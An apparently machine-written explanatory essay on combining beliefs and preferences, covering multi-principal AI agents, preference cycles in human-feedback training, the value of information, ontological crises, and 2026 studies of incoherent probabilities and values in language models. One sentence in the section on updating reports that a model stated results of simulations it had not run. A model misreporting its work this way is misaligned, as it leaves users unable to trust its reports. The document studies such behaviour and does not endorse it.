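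Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proved a general version of this in 1979. They assumed that a group's beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs and its values only on its members' values, that the group adopts any beliefs its members share, and that it never chooses one option when everyone prefers another. Under these assumptions, the group's beliefs must always be those of one particular member. Mongin showed in 1995 that a similar problem arises even without combining beliefs and values separately. If the members' credences and utilities differ enough, a group that maximizes expected utility and follows every unanimous preference has to copy one member's preferences.

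Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler, who discussed the duel in 2004, concluded that a group should have to follow a unanimous preference only when its members agree on the probabilities of all the events that matter to the choice. They proved that a group that maximizes expected utility meets this condition only if its credences are a weighted average of the members' credences and its utilities are a weighted sum of theirs. With equal weights, the duellists' adviser has credence 0.5 that each man will win and advises against the duel.

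This seems right for the duel but less clearly right for every choice. When two investors trade a share because one expects its price to rise and the other expects it to fall, they can't both be right, yet few people would want an adviser to stop them. The condition also allows some agreement that looks spurious. The board members all gave the first bet the same probability, so under this proposal the board would accept it, even though its members liked it for opposite reasons.

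### An AI with several principals

In 2017, the AI researcher Andrew Critch studied an AI that serves two people who disagree about facts. He kept the requirement that Gilboa and colleagues weakened, which is that the AI's policy be Pareto optimal when each person judges policies by their own beliefs. This means that no other policy is better for one person without being worse for the other. Critch proved that such a policy has to shift priority over time towards the person whose beliefs better predict what the AI observes.

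Suppose the purchasing agent controls a truck that finance and production both want for a day. Finance gives the shipment a 0.9 chance of being late, and production gives it 0.3. The agent could give each department half a day. It could instead give finance the whole day if the shipment is late, and production the whole day if it is on time. Finance then expects 0.9 of a day and production expects 0.7, so both prefer this plan to an equal split.

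In general, the agent starts with a weight for each principal and multiplies it by the probability that principal assigned to what the agent has observed. If the departments start with equal weights and the shipment is late, finance's wishes count three times as much as production's from then on. The board that averaged once and then updated changed its weights in the same way, but those weights affected only the group's beliefs, while these determine how much each principal's preferences count.

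An agent that combined the departments' beliefs into one credence and gave their wishes fixed weights would usually miss plans like this. But Critch's standard also favors bets that at least one side is wrong to accept. If the only alternative to the duel is not fighting, an AI that meets the standard has to choose the duel, because both men expect to gain from it. Production might also agree to the plan for the truck today but object next month, when the agent keeps putting finance first because of one late shipment. Critch's result describes what people would agree to before the evidence arrives, and doesn't show that the outcome will seem fair to them afterwards.

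### Cycles in human feedback

Developers have to combine people's preferences whenever they train a language model on human feedback. Usually, people compare pairs of answers, and the developers train a reward model to give each answer a score that predicts which one people will prefer. They then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. But majority preferences can form a cycle, which scores can't represent. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) gives an example in which three people, each with consistent preferences, together produce a cycle where each answer beats the next by two to one, as the suppliers did.

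*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that, with enough data and no limits on the scores it can assign, the reward model ranks answers by how often people prefer them to a randomly chosen alternative. This is a voting rule called the Borda count. In the supplier cycle, each option beats one rival with two thirds of the votes and loses to the other with one third, so the reward model gives all three the same score, just as it would if everyone were indifferent between them.

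Because the Borda count fails Arrow's fourth condition, a small change in the list of answers can break this tie. If we add an exact copy of B to the cycle, A beats two rivals instead of one. Its average share of the vote rises from 1/2 to 5/9, while C's falls to 4/9. A now comes first, although nobody has changed their mind. This is a practical problem because language models often produce many versions of the same answer.

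*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) points out that the Borda count can also pass over an answer that most people like best. Suppose three people out of five rank answer X first, Y second and Z third, and the other two rank Y first, Z second and X third. X beats each rival with 60% of the votes. Y gets 40% against X but 100% against Z, an average of 70%, so the reward model scores Y highest. That may be a reasonable compromise, since nobody ranks Y last, but the developers may not know they have chosen it. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports that the usual method does respect majorities if only one person judges each pair, though the "majority" on each pair is then just that person. Each comparison is all or nothing in that case, so an answer that wins all its comparisons comes first.

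*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model can represent majority preferences only if they contain no cycle. It also proves that, with at least three people, the chance of a cycle approaches certainty very quickly as the number of answers grows. This second result assumes that people's rankings are partly random, so that any ranking is possible. Cycles may be rarer in practice, because people often agree that some answers are bad and developers usually compare only a few answers at a time.

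*TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) found far fewer cycles in practice. Two groups of five professional designers compared images from four AI systems on criteria such as typography and colour. No designer's own choices formed a cycle, and the rates of cycles in the majority comparisons were no higher than the roughly 21% expected if the designers had ranked the images at random. With only four images per request, this doesn't contradict the theorem, but it suggests that cycles are far from inevitable in the data developers collect.

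### Keeping the cycle

A developer who doesn't want to force one ranking on people can train the model to give a mixture of answers. In the supplier cycle, any single choice loses to one of its rivals by two to one, but an agent that picks each supplier with probability 1/3 ties with every rival on average. Against A, it ties when it picks A, wins a third of the votes when it picks B, and wins two thirds when it picks C, for an average of half. Voting theorists call this mixture a maximal lottery. If an exact copy of B is added, B and its copy share B's third, and A and C keep theirs.

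Nash learning from human feedback applies this idea to language models. Developers train a model to predict which of two answers people will prefer, rather than to score each answer. They then train the language model to win these comparisons as often as possible against any rival, usually by having it compete with versions of itself. The language model learns to give the answer that beats all others if there is one, and otherwise to vary its answers. Liu and colleagues prove that when it varies them, it uses at least three, provided there are no ties. Halpern and colleagues also report that when each person makes only one comparison, no other method has a substantially better worst-case guarantee for people's total welfare.

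Other methods also keep the cycle. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) describes one that repeatedly moves from the current answer to another that people tend to prefer, so it can keep moving around a cycle instead of settling. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) tests a preference model on artificial data in which one answer beats three others that form a cycle. The model learned the best answer first and then the cycle, so keeping cycles needn't prevent a model from recognizing a clear winner. Developers can also train several reward models, each with a consistent ranking, that together reproduce the disagreement. Unlike a single mixture of answers, this keeps the different points of view separate.

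A mixture reveals a disagreement only to someone who sees many answers. A user who asks once gets one answer, with no sign that most people would have preferred a different one. A purchasing agent that picked its supplier at random would treat the departments fairly over many orders, but it wouldn't tell anyone that the departments disagreed.

Cycles in training data can arise even without disagreement between people. In *Back to Blackwell*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a language model as the judge, as many developers now do, and asked it to compare several answers to each of 100 requests. Its preferences often formed cycles when there were enough answers. The cycles became less common, but didn't disappear, when the judge considered one item on a checklist at a time instead of all of them together. So some cycles seem to have come from combining criteria, and others from the judge's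 inconsistency on a single criterion.

Zhang and colleagues then trained a model to do well against strong rivals on whichever criterion it was weakest. The judge preferred its answers to the original model's about three quarters of the time. The method also improved scores on two outside tests of conversation and instruction following, though another AI judge scored both tests. This shows that developers can train on cyclic preferences without first turning them into a single ranking. But when one judge's preferences form a cycle within a single criterion, the cycle doesn't reflect disagreement between people, and developers might do better to repair the judge.

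## Does repairing beliefs first make preference conflicts disappear?

Repairing beliefs first removes preference conflicts that come from inconsistent beliefs about how to reach a goal. It doesn't remove conflicts between goals, and better beliefs sometimes create such conflicts or make a goal's meaning unclear.

### Preferences that follow from beliefs

A preference is final if an agent wants something for itself, and instrumental if the agent wants it because of what it believes it leads to. Suppose the purchasing agent's preferences among suppliers are all instrumental, because it cares only about on-time delivery. Each time it compares two suppliers, it estimates their chances of delivering on time from whichever records it finds first, so its estimates shift:

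| Comparison | Estimates | Supplier preferred |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | A 0.8, B 0.7 | A |
| B against C | B 0.75, C 0.7 | B |
| C against A | C 0.8, A 0.75 | C |

The three preferences again form a cycle, but this time each one follows correctly from the credences behind it. The cycle arises because the agent has two credences about each supplier. If it replaces each pair with the average, its credence in on-time delivery is 0.775 for A, 0.75 for C and 0.725 for B. It then ranks A first, C second and B third, which removes the cycle without changing the goal.

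None of the three minimal repairs to the preferences would have produced this ranking, because each reverses only one preference and averaging the estimates reverses two. The agent's estimates therefore don't support the smallest change to its preferences. A minimal repair also might not last, because the estimates could shift again and bring the cycle back.

Any repair that leaves the agent with one estimate per supplier removes the cycle, whether or not it uses averaging, because the agent then ranks all three by those estimates. If the 0.8 for C came from last month's deliveries and the 0.7 from an old review, the agent should probably keep the 0.8, which puts C first.

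The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a simpler example in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Once Fred learns this, he will want box B, and his wish for a diamond does not have to change.

The best argument for starting with beliefs is that correcting one belief can fix many preferences. If the agent corrects only an instrumental preference, the mistaken belief remains and will produce more bad ones. The agent may also waste time on preferences it would have dropped once it knew more.

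### Conflicts that survive

Two people can agree about all the facts and still choose differently. In *A Classification of Cognitive Agents*, Dastani and van der Torre (2002) imagine two friends who each owe money, want a holiday and intend to go to a conference. Both believe they can afford only one of the three. One pays the debt and the other tries to book a holiday. They have to choose because of their shared belief, but it doesn't determine which option they choose.

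A single agent can be in the same position. The cycle caused by regret over fuel prices involved no mistaken belief, since the agent knew every price and probability. To break a cycle like that, the agent would have to change one of its intrinsic preferences.

Learning more can also create a conflict. Suppose the purchasing agent wants to pay as little as possible and to avoid suppliers that use forced labour. As long as it believes that none of its suppliers use forced labour, the two goals don't conflict. If it then learns that the cheapest one does, its beliefs become more accurate, but its goals now conflict.

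An agent can try to tell which kind of conflict it has by asking what it would prefer if its estimates were equal. If it no longer cares which supplier it gets, its preferences were instrumental. If the cycle remains, the problem is in what it wants. An outside observer may be unable to tell which kind of conflict it is from the agent's choices alone.

### Agents that put beliefs first

Some researchers have designed agents that give priority to beliefs. *The BOID Architecture* (Broersen, Dastani and colleagues, 2001) describes a program with four components, which produce beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires. Each component is a list of if-then rules. The program starts with its observations and adds the rules' conclusions one at a time. It can't apply a rule whose conclusion contradicts something it has already added, so when two components conflict, it keeps the conclusion of the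 one that goes first.

The order of the components defines the type of agent. A selfish agent puts desires before obligations, and a social agent does the reverse. A stable agent puts its existing intentions before both, so that it doesn't keep changing its plans. Of the 24 possible orders, Broersen and colleagues consider only the six that put beliefs first, and they call agents with these orders realistic.

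Suppose the purchasing agent observes that a truck has broken down, and has these rules:

- Belief: if the truck has broken down, the shipment will be late.
- Desire: the shipment will be on time.
- Intention: if the shipment will be late, buy backup stock.

| Rule | Beliefs before desires | Desires before beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Adds "late" | Blocked by "on time" |
| Desire | Blocked by "late" | Adds "on time" |
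| Intention | Adds "buy backup stock" | Doesn't apply |

An agent that puts its desires first engages in wishful thinking. It treats the shipment as on time because it wants it to be, so it buys no backup stock and the factory stops. A realistic agent wants on-time delivery just as much but doesn't plan on getting it.

Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts (2022), in *BOID\**, justify giving beliefs priority over desires by direction of fit, an idea they trace to the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A belief ought to fit the world, so an agent should change it when the two don't match, whereas a desire that doesn't match the world gives the agent a reason to change the world.

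However, putting beliefs first doesn't always prevent wishful thinking. Pandžić and colleagues discuss an agent that wants decaf coffee and believes that it can have some only if the café has it, but doesn't know whether the café does. A programmer might write the belief as "if I have decaf, decaf is available". No belief blocks the desire, so the program adds "I have decaf" and concludes that decaf is available. In their revised design, the agent has to check that decaf is available before it adopts the goal.

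An agent also has to be careful when it works out new desires from its beliefs. Broersen, Dastani and van der Torre (2005) note in *Beliefs, Obligations, Intentions, and Desires as Components in an Agent Architecture* that someone can want to go to the dentist, and believe it will hurt, without wanting the pain. Better beliefs should change the means an agent wants to use, but they shouldn't make it want every side effect of those means.

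The realistic order could also make an agent too passive. If a courier could still bring the parts on time, an unconditional belief that they will be late would stop the agent from sending one. The agent should instead believe that the parts will be late unless it sends a courier.

No order of the four components can settle a conflict within one of them, such as a duty to be honest that clashes with a duty to be polite. If two rules rank equally, the program can produce two sets of goals, and another component has to choose between them. A designer can rank the rules one by one, but that requires judging which matters more. For example, someone who has promised to meet a friend for lunch passes a drowning child on the way. Pandžić and colleagues point out that the original program will help the child if the designer ranks that duty higher, but that the program doesn't contain the reason for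 the ranking.

### Good's theorem

A general argument also supports improving one's beliefs before acting. In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers an agent's expected utility. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) describes earlier versions by Frank Ramsey in an unpublished note and by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson in 1931.

Suppose the purchasing agent is again deciding whether to buy backup stock. Its credence that the shipment will be late is 0.4, and it assigns a utility of −35 to buying the stock and −100 to a stoppage. It can first check a free tracking page, which is equally likely to show a problem or no problem. The chance of a late shipment is 0.7 if the page shows a problem and 0.1 if it doesn't.

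| | Page shows a problem | Page shows no problem | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy backup stock | −35 | −35 | −35 |
| Don't buy | −70 | −10 | −40 |
| Best choice after looking | −35 | −10 | −22.5 |

If the agent chooses now, it buys the stock, with an expected value of −35. If it looks at the page first, it buys only when the page shows a problem, which raises the expected value to −22.5.

The proof works the same way for any number of options. Let P(e) be the probability of learning e, and let EU(a | e) be the expected utility of option a once the agent has learned e. An agent that chooses now can expect

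maxₐ Σₑ P(e) EU(a | e),

and an agent that learns first can expect

Σₑ P(e) maxₐ EU(a | e).

Let a* be the option that is best now. After learning any evidence e, the agent can still choose a*, so its best option given e is at least as good as a* given e. Multiplying both sides by P(e) and summing over every e the agent might learn shows that learning first is at least as good as choosing now. Bradley and Steele (2016) write in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* that the average of the maximums is at least as high as the maximum average. Learning first is strictly better unless some option would be best whatever the agent learned.

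The theorem is about what the agent can expect, so the agent can still be unlucky. The page might show no problem even though the shipment will be late. The agent would then skip the backup stock and the factory would stop, but looking at the page would still have been the right decision.

### When free information can do harm

Good's proof assumes coherent credences and a settled utility function. Suppose the agent's overall credence in a late shipment is 0.2, but it expects the page to raise that credence to 0.7 or lower it to 0.1 with equal probability. If it doesn't look, it skips the stock and expects −20. Looking reduces its expected payoff to −22.5, so it would pay up to 2.5 to avoid seeing a useful page.

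The agent goes wrong because 0.2 isn't the average of 0.7 and 0.1. *Learning experiences and the value of knowledge* (2014) shows that if learning doesn't foreseeably lead to harmful decisions, an agent's present credences have to equal the average of the credences it expects to have later. An agent with incoherent credences may therefore have to repair some of them before it can trust its judgment about what else to find out.

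Coherent credences aren't enough either, because Good's proof also needs the agent to be certain that it will update by conditionalization, as Neth shows in *Rational Aversion to Information*. Suppose the purchasing agent thinks it might misread the page and do the opposite of what it should. If it misreads, its expected value is −52.5, the average of −70 and −35. If it thinks the chance of misreading is above about 42%, it does better to buy the stock without looking. A bounded agent can have good reasons to doubt how it will handle new information.

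Credences can also be indeterminate. In an example from Bradley and Steele, two urns hold ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but you have no idea how they are divided between the urns. Someone will toss a fair coin to choose an urn, then draw a marble from it. You can take a bet that wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. Your credence in black is 0.5, so the bet has an expected utility of 1.

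Now suppose you can find out for free which urn it will be. You know nothing about what either urn contains, so your credence in black would spread from 0.5 to the whole range from 0 to 1. The expected utility of the bet could then be anything from −1 to 3. If your rule is to choose the option with the best worst case, you would turn the bet down and get 0. If you foresee this, you will pay almost 1 to remain ignorant. Bradley and Steele prefer a more permissive rule, which sometimes allows an agent to pay to avoid free evidence but never requires it to.

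Preference gaps, which Hare (2010) discusses in *Take the sugar*, can cause the same trouble. Suppose the purchasing agent has a gap between suppliers A and B. A coin toss decided which of two sealed envelopes holds a contract with A and which holds a contract with B. The envelope on the right also contains a 10-dollar discount.

If the agent hasn't looked inside the envelopes, it should take the one on the right. Each is equally likely to contain either contract, so the discount makes the right one better on average, however the agent might fill the gap in its preferences. But if it looks inside first, it will see A without the discount and B with it, or the reverse, and it has no preference between those. If it then picks at random, it will get the discount only half the time. It would do better not to look, or to commit to the right-hand envelope beforehand.

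### Beliefs that leave a goal undefined

An agent can replace its whole model of the world with a better one and find that its goal no longer makes sense. Peter de Blanc called this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). In his example, an agent that knows only classical physics wants to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. It then switches to a quantum model that may not mention atoms. Its new beliefs could be coherent and far more accurate, but it can't use them to pursue its goal until it decides what the goal now means.

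De Blanc proposes translating the goal by matching the new model's states to the old model's. A computer searches for a match that makes the two models' predictions about the results of the agent's actions and what it will observe agree as closely as possible. The agent then values each new state by the old states that match it.

In his test case, an agent wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor that it thinks has four squares, then learns that it has five. The program matched each end of the old corridor to the same end of the new one, and split the new middle square about equally between the two old inner squares. The translated goal was still to stand at the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

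The answer would be less obvious if the agent had wanted to stand on the second square from the left. The same translation would give that square a utility of 1 and the middle square a utility of about 0.5. Whether the middle square is really half as good depends on why the agent wanted to be on the second square, which can't be determined by matching the two models. De Blanc presents the method as a first attempt that works only for a certain kind of simple model and would take too much computation for large ones.

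The same problem can arise outside physics. Suppose the purchasing agent's goal is to maximize the number of orders that arrive on time, and it learns that suppliers often split an order, so that half the parts arrive on Monday and half on Thursday. It then needs to determine whether a split order counts as on time. If the agent wants punctual orders only to keep the factory running, it can work out the answer from which parts the factory needs first. But if it wants them for their own sake, it has to decide what counts before it can use its better records.

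### Which beliefs are worth repairing?

An agent's preferences also determine which beliefs it should spend time on. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) models the value of information as how much an agent can expect that information to improve the result of its best choice. This depends on the agent's utilities as well as its credences. *Making Information More Valuable* (2022) examines which changes to an agent's decision would make the agent value information more.

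The tracking page was worth 12.5 to the purchasing agent because a stoppage had a utility of −100. The page would be worth nothing if that utility were −40 or −400. At −40, the agent would never buy backup stock, since not buying would have an expected utility of only −28 even with a 0.7 chance of a late shipment. At −400, the agent would always buy, since not buying would have an expected utility of −40 even with a 0.1 chance.

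Now suppose finance puts the utility of a stoppage at −40 and production puts it at −400. They disagree about whether to buy the stock, and nothing on the page could change either department's mind. An agent that follows a rule of repairing beliefs first would spend its time improving an estimate that makes no difference, when it should be asking how bad a stoppage really is. (That may turn out to be partly a factual question, but it isn't a question about the shipment.)

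Thinking about one's values can be worthwhile for much the same reason as gathering evidence. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, prove a counterpart of Good's theorem for an agent that considers its options in more detail. Suppose the purchasing agent values an order from A at 10 but hasn't considered whether it would want delivery by road or by rail. It expects to value one at 14 and the other at 6, but has no idea which. The average is still 10, but after thinking about it, the agent can choose the delivery method it values at 14.

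This kind of thinking can sometimes remove a conflict. In London and Mohseni's example, an arborist and a baker both claim a rare orange. Once they consider what they want it for, they find that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so both can have everything they care about. The same can happen to one agent with two competing values if it looks more closely at its options and finds one that is better by both values. The proof shows only that this is possible, under fairly mild conditions.

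If thinking takes time and each further step gains less than the last, an agent should keep thinking as long as it expects the benefit of the next step to outweigh the time it takes. It could apply the same test to gathering evidence, and choose the step with the largest expected benefit for the time it takes. That step might be checking a delivery record or asking what the delivery is for.

Like Good's theorem, London and Mohseni's assumes that the agent already has a utility function, so it doesn't cover an agent with cyclic preferences. The orange example also shows that it can be hard to separate improving preferences from improving beliefs. The baker may have clarified a value by thinking about the rind, but the arborist learned a fact about the baker.

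### Knowing more before reconciling wants

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* applies the knowledge-first idea to everyone at once. Yudkowsky proposes that a very powerful AI should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. The AI would look for agreement among these wishes rather than people's current ones.

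Some of the knowledge would be about people's own motives. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says he wants to protect others from Steve. His real motive is hatred, though he believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill. Yudkowsky would not count the killing as part of what Fred really wants, because a Fred who understood himself and had become the person he hoped to be would be horrified by it.

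The main objection is that better-informed wishes might still conflict. Finance, production and quality control could know everything about the three suppliers and still rank them in ways that produce a majority cycle. The result might also depend on what people learned first or whom they talked to. Yudkowsky accepts that different possible future versions of Fred would probably design different AIs. He calls it "spread" when a person's improved wishes are unpredictable and "muddle" when they contradict each other, as when someone would refuse a banana if they got one and complain if they didn't.

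He answers that the AI should act only where people's wishes agree strongly enough, and should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If the wishes are too chaotic, it should leave the problem alone and call a programmer, or shut down. *SIAI CV critique*, an early response to the proposal, also discusses the possibility that the AI finds no reliable collective wish. Stopping is a sensible precaution, but it does not resolve the conflict.

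Under the proposal, some of Fred's preferences come before knowledge. Before the AI works out what an improved Fred would want it to do, it has to ask which of his desires he wants it to take into account. Fred might want it to ignore his hatred of Steve. If he has conflicting preferences about that, more facts about Steve may not help him decide.

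## How inconsistent are current language models, and what does training change?

Language models tested in 2026 often gave probabilities that fit no single distribution and made choices that fit no single ranking, especially when related questions came in separate conversations. Training a small model against a simulated bettor can make its probabilities much more coherent, but it sometimes also makes them useless.

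### Forecasts about stocks

Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models with questions about stock returns. They picked 50 dates in the second half of 2025 and two stocks for each date, which made 100 cases. In each case, a model saw the stock's last 60 daily returns, but not its name, and estimated the chance that the next day's return would fall in a given range. The four basic ranges were a large fall, a small fall, a small rise and a large rise, where "large" meant at least about one standard deviation, a measure of how much the stock's returns usually vary. The 14 questions covered these ranges and every combination of two or three of them. They asked each question in a separate conversation, as if each came from a different user.

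In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a small fall, 0.3833 to a small rise, and 0.8167 to a small move in either direction, although the first two add up to only 0.7833. A bettor could buy a third of a ticket on the fall and a third of a ticket on the rise from the model, and sell the model a third of a ticket on a move in either direction, for a guaranteed profit of about 0.011 on a total stake of 1.

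The average arbitrage profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. This profit equals the distance from a model's forecasts to the nearest coherent set, so Mistral Small would typically have to change at least one of its 14 forecasts by about 0.2 to become coherent. The models answered to four decimal places, so rounding can't explain even the smallest figure.

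Accuracy varied much less, with average Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216. This is partly because an error of 0.1 in a probability adds only 0.01 to the expected score, and most of the rest of the score comes from the unpredictability of stock returns, which affects every model equally. The more coherent models still tended to be more accurate. The rank correlation between coherence and accuracy was 0.91, where 1 would mean that both measures rank the models identically.

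Andrews and Sarkar tested how wording affects coherence only on GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent of the 15 models. Adding an irrelevant remark to each question could raise the arbitrage profit available from its answers about tenfold. The remarks included "I had coffee this morning, by the way" and "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way". The two most harmful were a user's gut feeling that the probability was around 70% and an expression of optimism. A forecaster might reasonably treat a user's optimism as weak evidence about a stock, but all 14 answers should then change in a way that keeps them coherent. If a mention of 70% pulls every answer towards 0.7, the probabilities of an event and its opposite will add up to more than 1.

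The model also became less coherent when it had relevant information, such as the company's name, and less coherent still when it also saw a news headline about the company. Little of the incoherence was random, since 95% of the answers were the same all five times the researchers asked, and averaging the five reduced it only slightly. But when the researchers put all 14 questions in one message, the incoherence almost disappeared.

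### One conversation or several

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found a similar contrast with questions about future events, such as whether a film will score 95% or more on a review site. They checked three rules: two descriptions of the same event should get the same probability, the probabilities of all possible outcomes should sum to 1, and a broader event should be at least as likely as a narrower one. When asked the questions in separate conversations, the three models they tested usually broke each rule in more than half of cases. In a single conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke the rules in 10% of cases and Gemma 4 in one case out of 30.

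Once a model has written 0.4 for "late", that number is in its context, and the model can use it to write 0.6 for "on time". Coherence within a conversation therefore shows that the model can apply the rules of probability, but not that it would give 0.4 again in a new conversation.

Language models can give inconsistent answers to just two related questions. In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) described 60 everyday and business situations to 16 models and asked separately for the probabilities of success and failure, which should add up to 100%. The average total was between 104% and 117% for 14 of the models, 95% for Claude Opus 4.6, and 92% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The error disappeared when the description stated the probability. Cho and Koshiyama call totals above 100% optimistic, but a model could also exceed 100% by overestimating the probability of failure.

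Models also update their probabilities more accurately when they reason before answering. Filbry and colleagues made up classes of proteins and experiments that could tell them apart, and gave the models all the probabilities they needed to work out which class a protein belonged to. Without reasoning, every model gave the right class a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian would. With reasoning, the newer models came close to the ideal. In a harder version that required a simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes reported the results of simulations it hadn't run. It matched the ideal once it could run code.

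### Do coherent values emerge with scale?

In 2025, Mazeika and colleagues made models choose between many pairs of outcomes and claimed that coherent values emerge as models get larger. According to Andrews, they found that larger models mostly satisfy the axioms of expected utility but sometimes have unappealing goals.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) object in *Incoherent Values?* that a utility function is easy to fit to a fixed set of choices, and that the real test is whether the preferences extend to new cases. If the purchasing agent prefers supplier A to B, it should also prefer A with faster delivery to B. If it instead prefers B to the faster version of A, its preferences form a cycle, because it presumably prefers the faster version of A to the original.

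They took outcomes from the earlier study and wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each, changing a single property, to make a seven-step "ladder". They kept 100 ladders after checking that the order of the steps was clear. A model then compared every step with each of 30 other outcomes 20 times, 10 times in each order. The model should choose a better step at least as often as a worse one. The table shows the share of cases in which the seven win rates against a given outcome never fell as the steps got better.

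| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

Reasoning helped every model in the table except GLM-4.5-Hybrid. Size didn't reliably help. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with no reasoning mode, scored 60.0%. When the models compared two steps of a ladder directly, they picked the better one about 97% of the time.

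One small dip anywhere in the seven win rates counts as a failure on this test, even though a curve with no reversals accounts for 93% of the variation in the win rates on average. Win rates that never change count as a pass. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score but also notably flat win rates, so some of its passes may mean only that the improvements made no difference to its choices. That isn't necessarily a fault, since an agent that always puts saving lives first can reasonably ignore small improvements to the alternative.

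Scores also depended on the subject. Models without reasoning averaged 68% for outcomes about life and species and 38% for those about personal freedom. Models with reasoning averaged 89% and 39%. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models may be reproducing disagreements in their training data, which contains more conflicting views about freedom than about saving lives, but they didn't test this.

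These results are compatible with Mazeika and colleagues' finding that larger models' choices fit a utility function. They show that a good fit to one list of outcomes doesn't guarantee consistent choices when the outcomes change slightly.

### Tests of the axioms

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested several families of models and is the source of the earlier finding that models comply better with the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms when they reason before answering. Prompts that suggested an emotion made compliance slightly worse but could greatly change the models' preferences. With reasoning and a neutral prompt, Qwen3 chose between a sure sum and a gamble almost entirely by expected value. After a prompt that suggested fear, it almost never gambled. A model can therefore be fairly consistent under each of two prompts and still have different preferences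 under each.

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had 12 mostly older models choose between investments described by expected return and risk. The models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning. Whenever one investment had a higher return and a lower risk, every model preferred it. Preference cycles were rare. On a scale where 1 is perfect transitivity, 11 of the models scored at least 0.95, and Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.86.

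The models did much worse on a different condition, which requires that adding a clearly inferior third investment not change how strongly a model favours one of the first two over the other. Scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.92. Such a change matters little when a model strongly prefers one investment, but it can reverse a close choice. Most models also strongly favoured one of the two letters labelling the investments when the investments were identical. To remove this bias, Buchanan and Foster asked each question in both orders and averaged the results before checking for cycles.

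### Moral choices and the order of the options

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) checked for cycles before averaging and found much less consistency. They described seven kinds of wrongdoing, including physical harm and disloyalty, and asked five models without reasoning which of two was worse. Each model made 12 sets of comparisons, one for each order of the options at each of six levels of severity.

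Wasson and colleagues counted the model's more likely answer to each comparison as its preference, and 36 of the 60 sets fitted a single ranking. Only about 1 set in 400 would fit a ranking if every comparison were a coin toss, so the choices were clearly not random. But only 8 sets fitted a ranking when the researchers required the model to favour one side of every comparison with a probability of at least 0.9.

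Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking, or whether there was a ranking at all, in 26 of 30 cases. In one case, physical harm moved from worst to second least bad in Grok's ranking of seven wrongs.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged all 12 sets for each model, four of the five models appeared to have a consistent ranking, with physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the least bad. For three of those four, none of the individual sets produced the same ranking as the average.

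For example, suppose the purchasing agent tends to pick whichever supplier comes first in the question. Asked to choose between A and B, B and C, and C and A, it picks A, B and C, which is a cycle. With each pair reversed, it picks B, C and A, which is the opposite cycle. If we average its answers over both orders, the cycles cancel out, and any slight remaining tendency to favour one supplier can look like a consistent ranking.

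Averaging over the order of the options is reasonable for finding out what the agent would prefer without order bias. But in a real choice the options come in one order, and the bias can decide the result. The high transitivity scores for investments may therefore overstate how consistent those models would be in use, although choices between investments described by two numbers each are probably also easier to make consistently than moral ones.

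### What ordinary training does

Developers first train a language model to predict text, producing a base model, and then train it to follow instructions and hold conversations. Cho and Koshiyama compared 11 base models with their conversational versions by adding the probabilities each gave to success and to failure, which should total 100%. The further training lowered the total in all five Qwen pairs and raised it in all four Llama pairs. This sometimes improved coherence, as with Qwen3 14B, whose average total fell from 116% to 100%. But the average moved further from 100% for Qwen3 1.7B, falling from 88% to 79%, and for Llama 3.1 8B, rising from 102% to 122%, although the researchers could read only about 60% of the Llama 3.1 8B base model's answers.

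The further training may have a larger effect on preferences. On Ajayi and colleagues' ladders, the base version of GLM-4.5 passed 10.1% of the time, and the later version without reasoning passed 79.5%. However, the researchers took the base model's preferences from its internal probabilities instead of its repeated answers, and this method may reveal more small dips.

Dragonevskiy proves that learning to predict text can itself cause incoherence. Suppose two writers contributed equally to a model's training data. One always writes that a shipment was late, and uses a formal style 80% of the time. The other always writes that it was on time, and uses an informal style 80% of the time. A model that predicts their texts perfectly will give "late" a probability of 0.8 after a formal question and 0.2 after an informal one. If a ticket pays $1 when the shipment was late, a bettor can buy one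 from the model for 20 cents, sell one to it for 80 cents, and make 60 cents whether or not the shipment was late.

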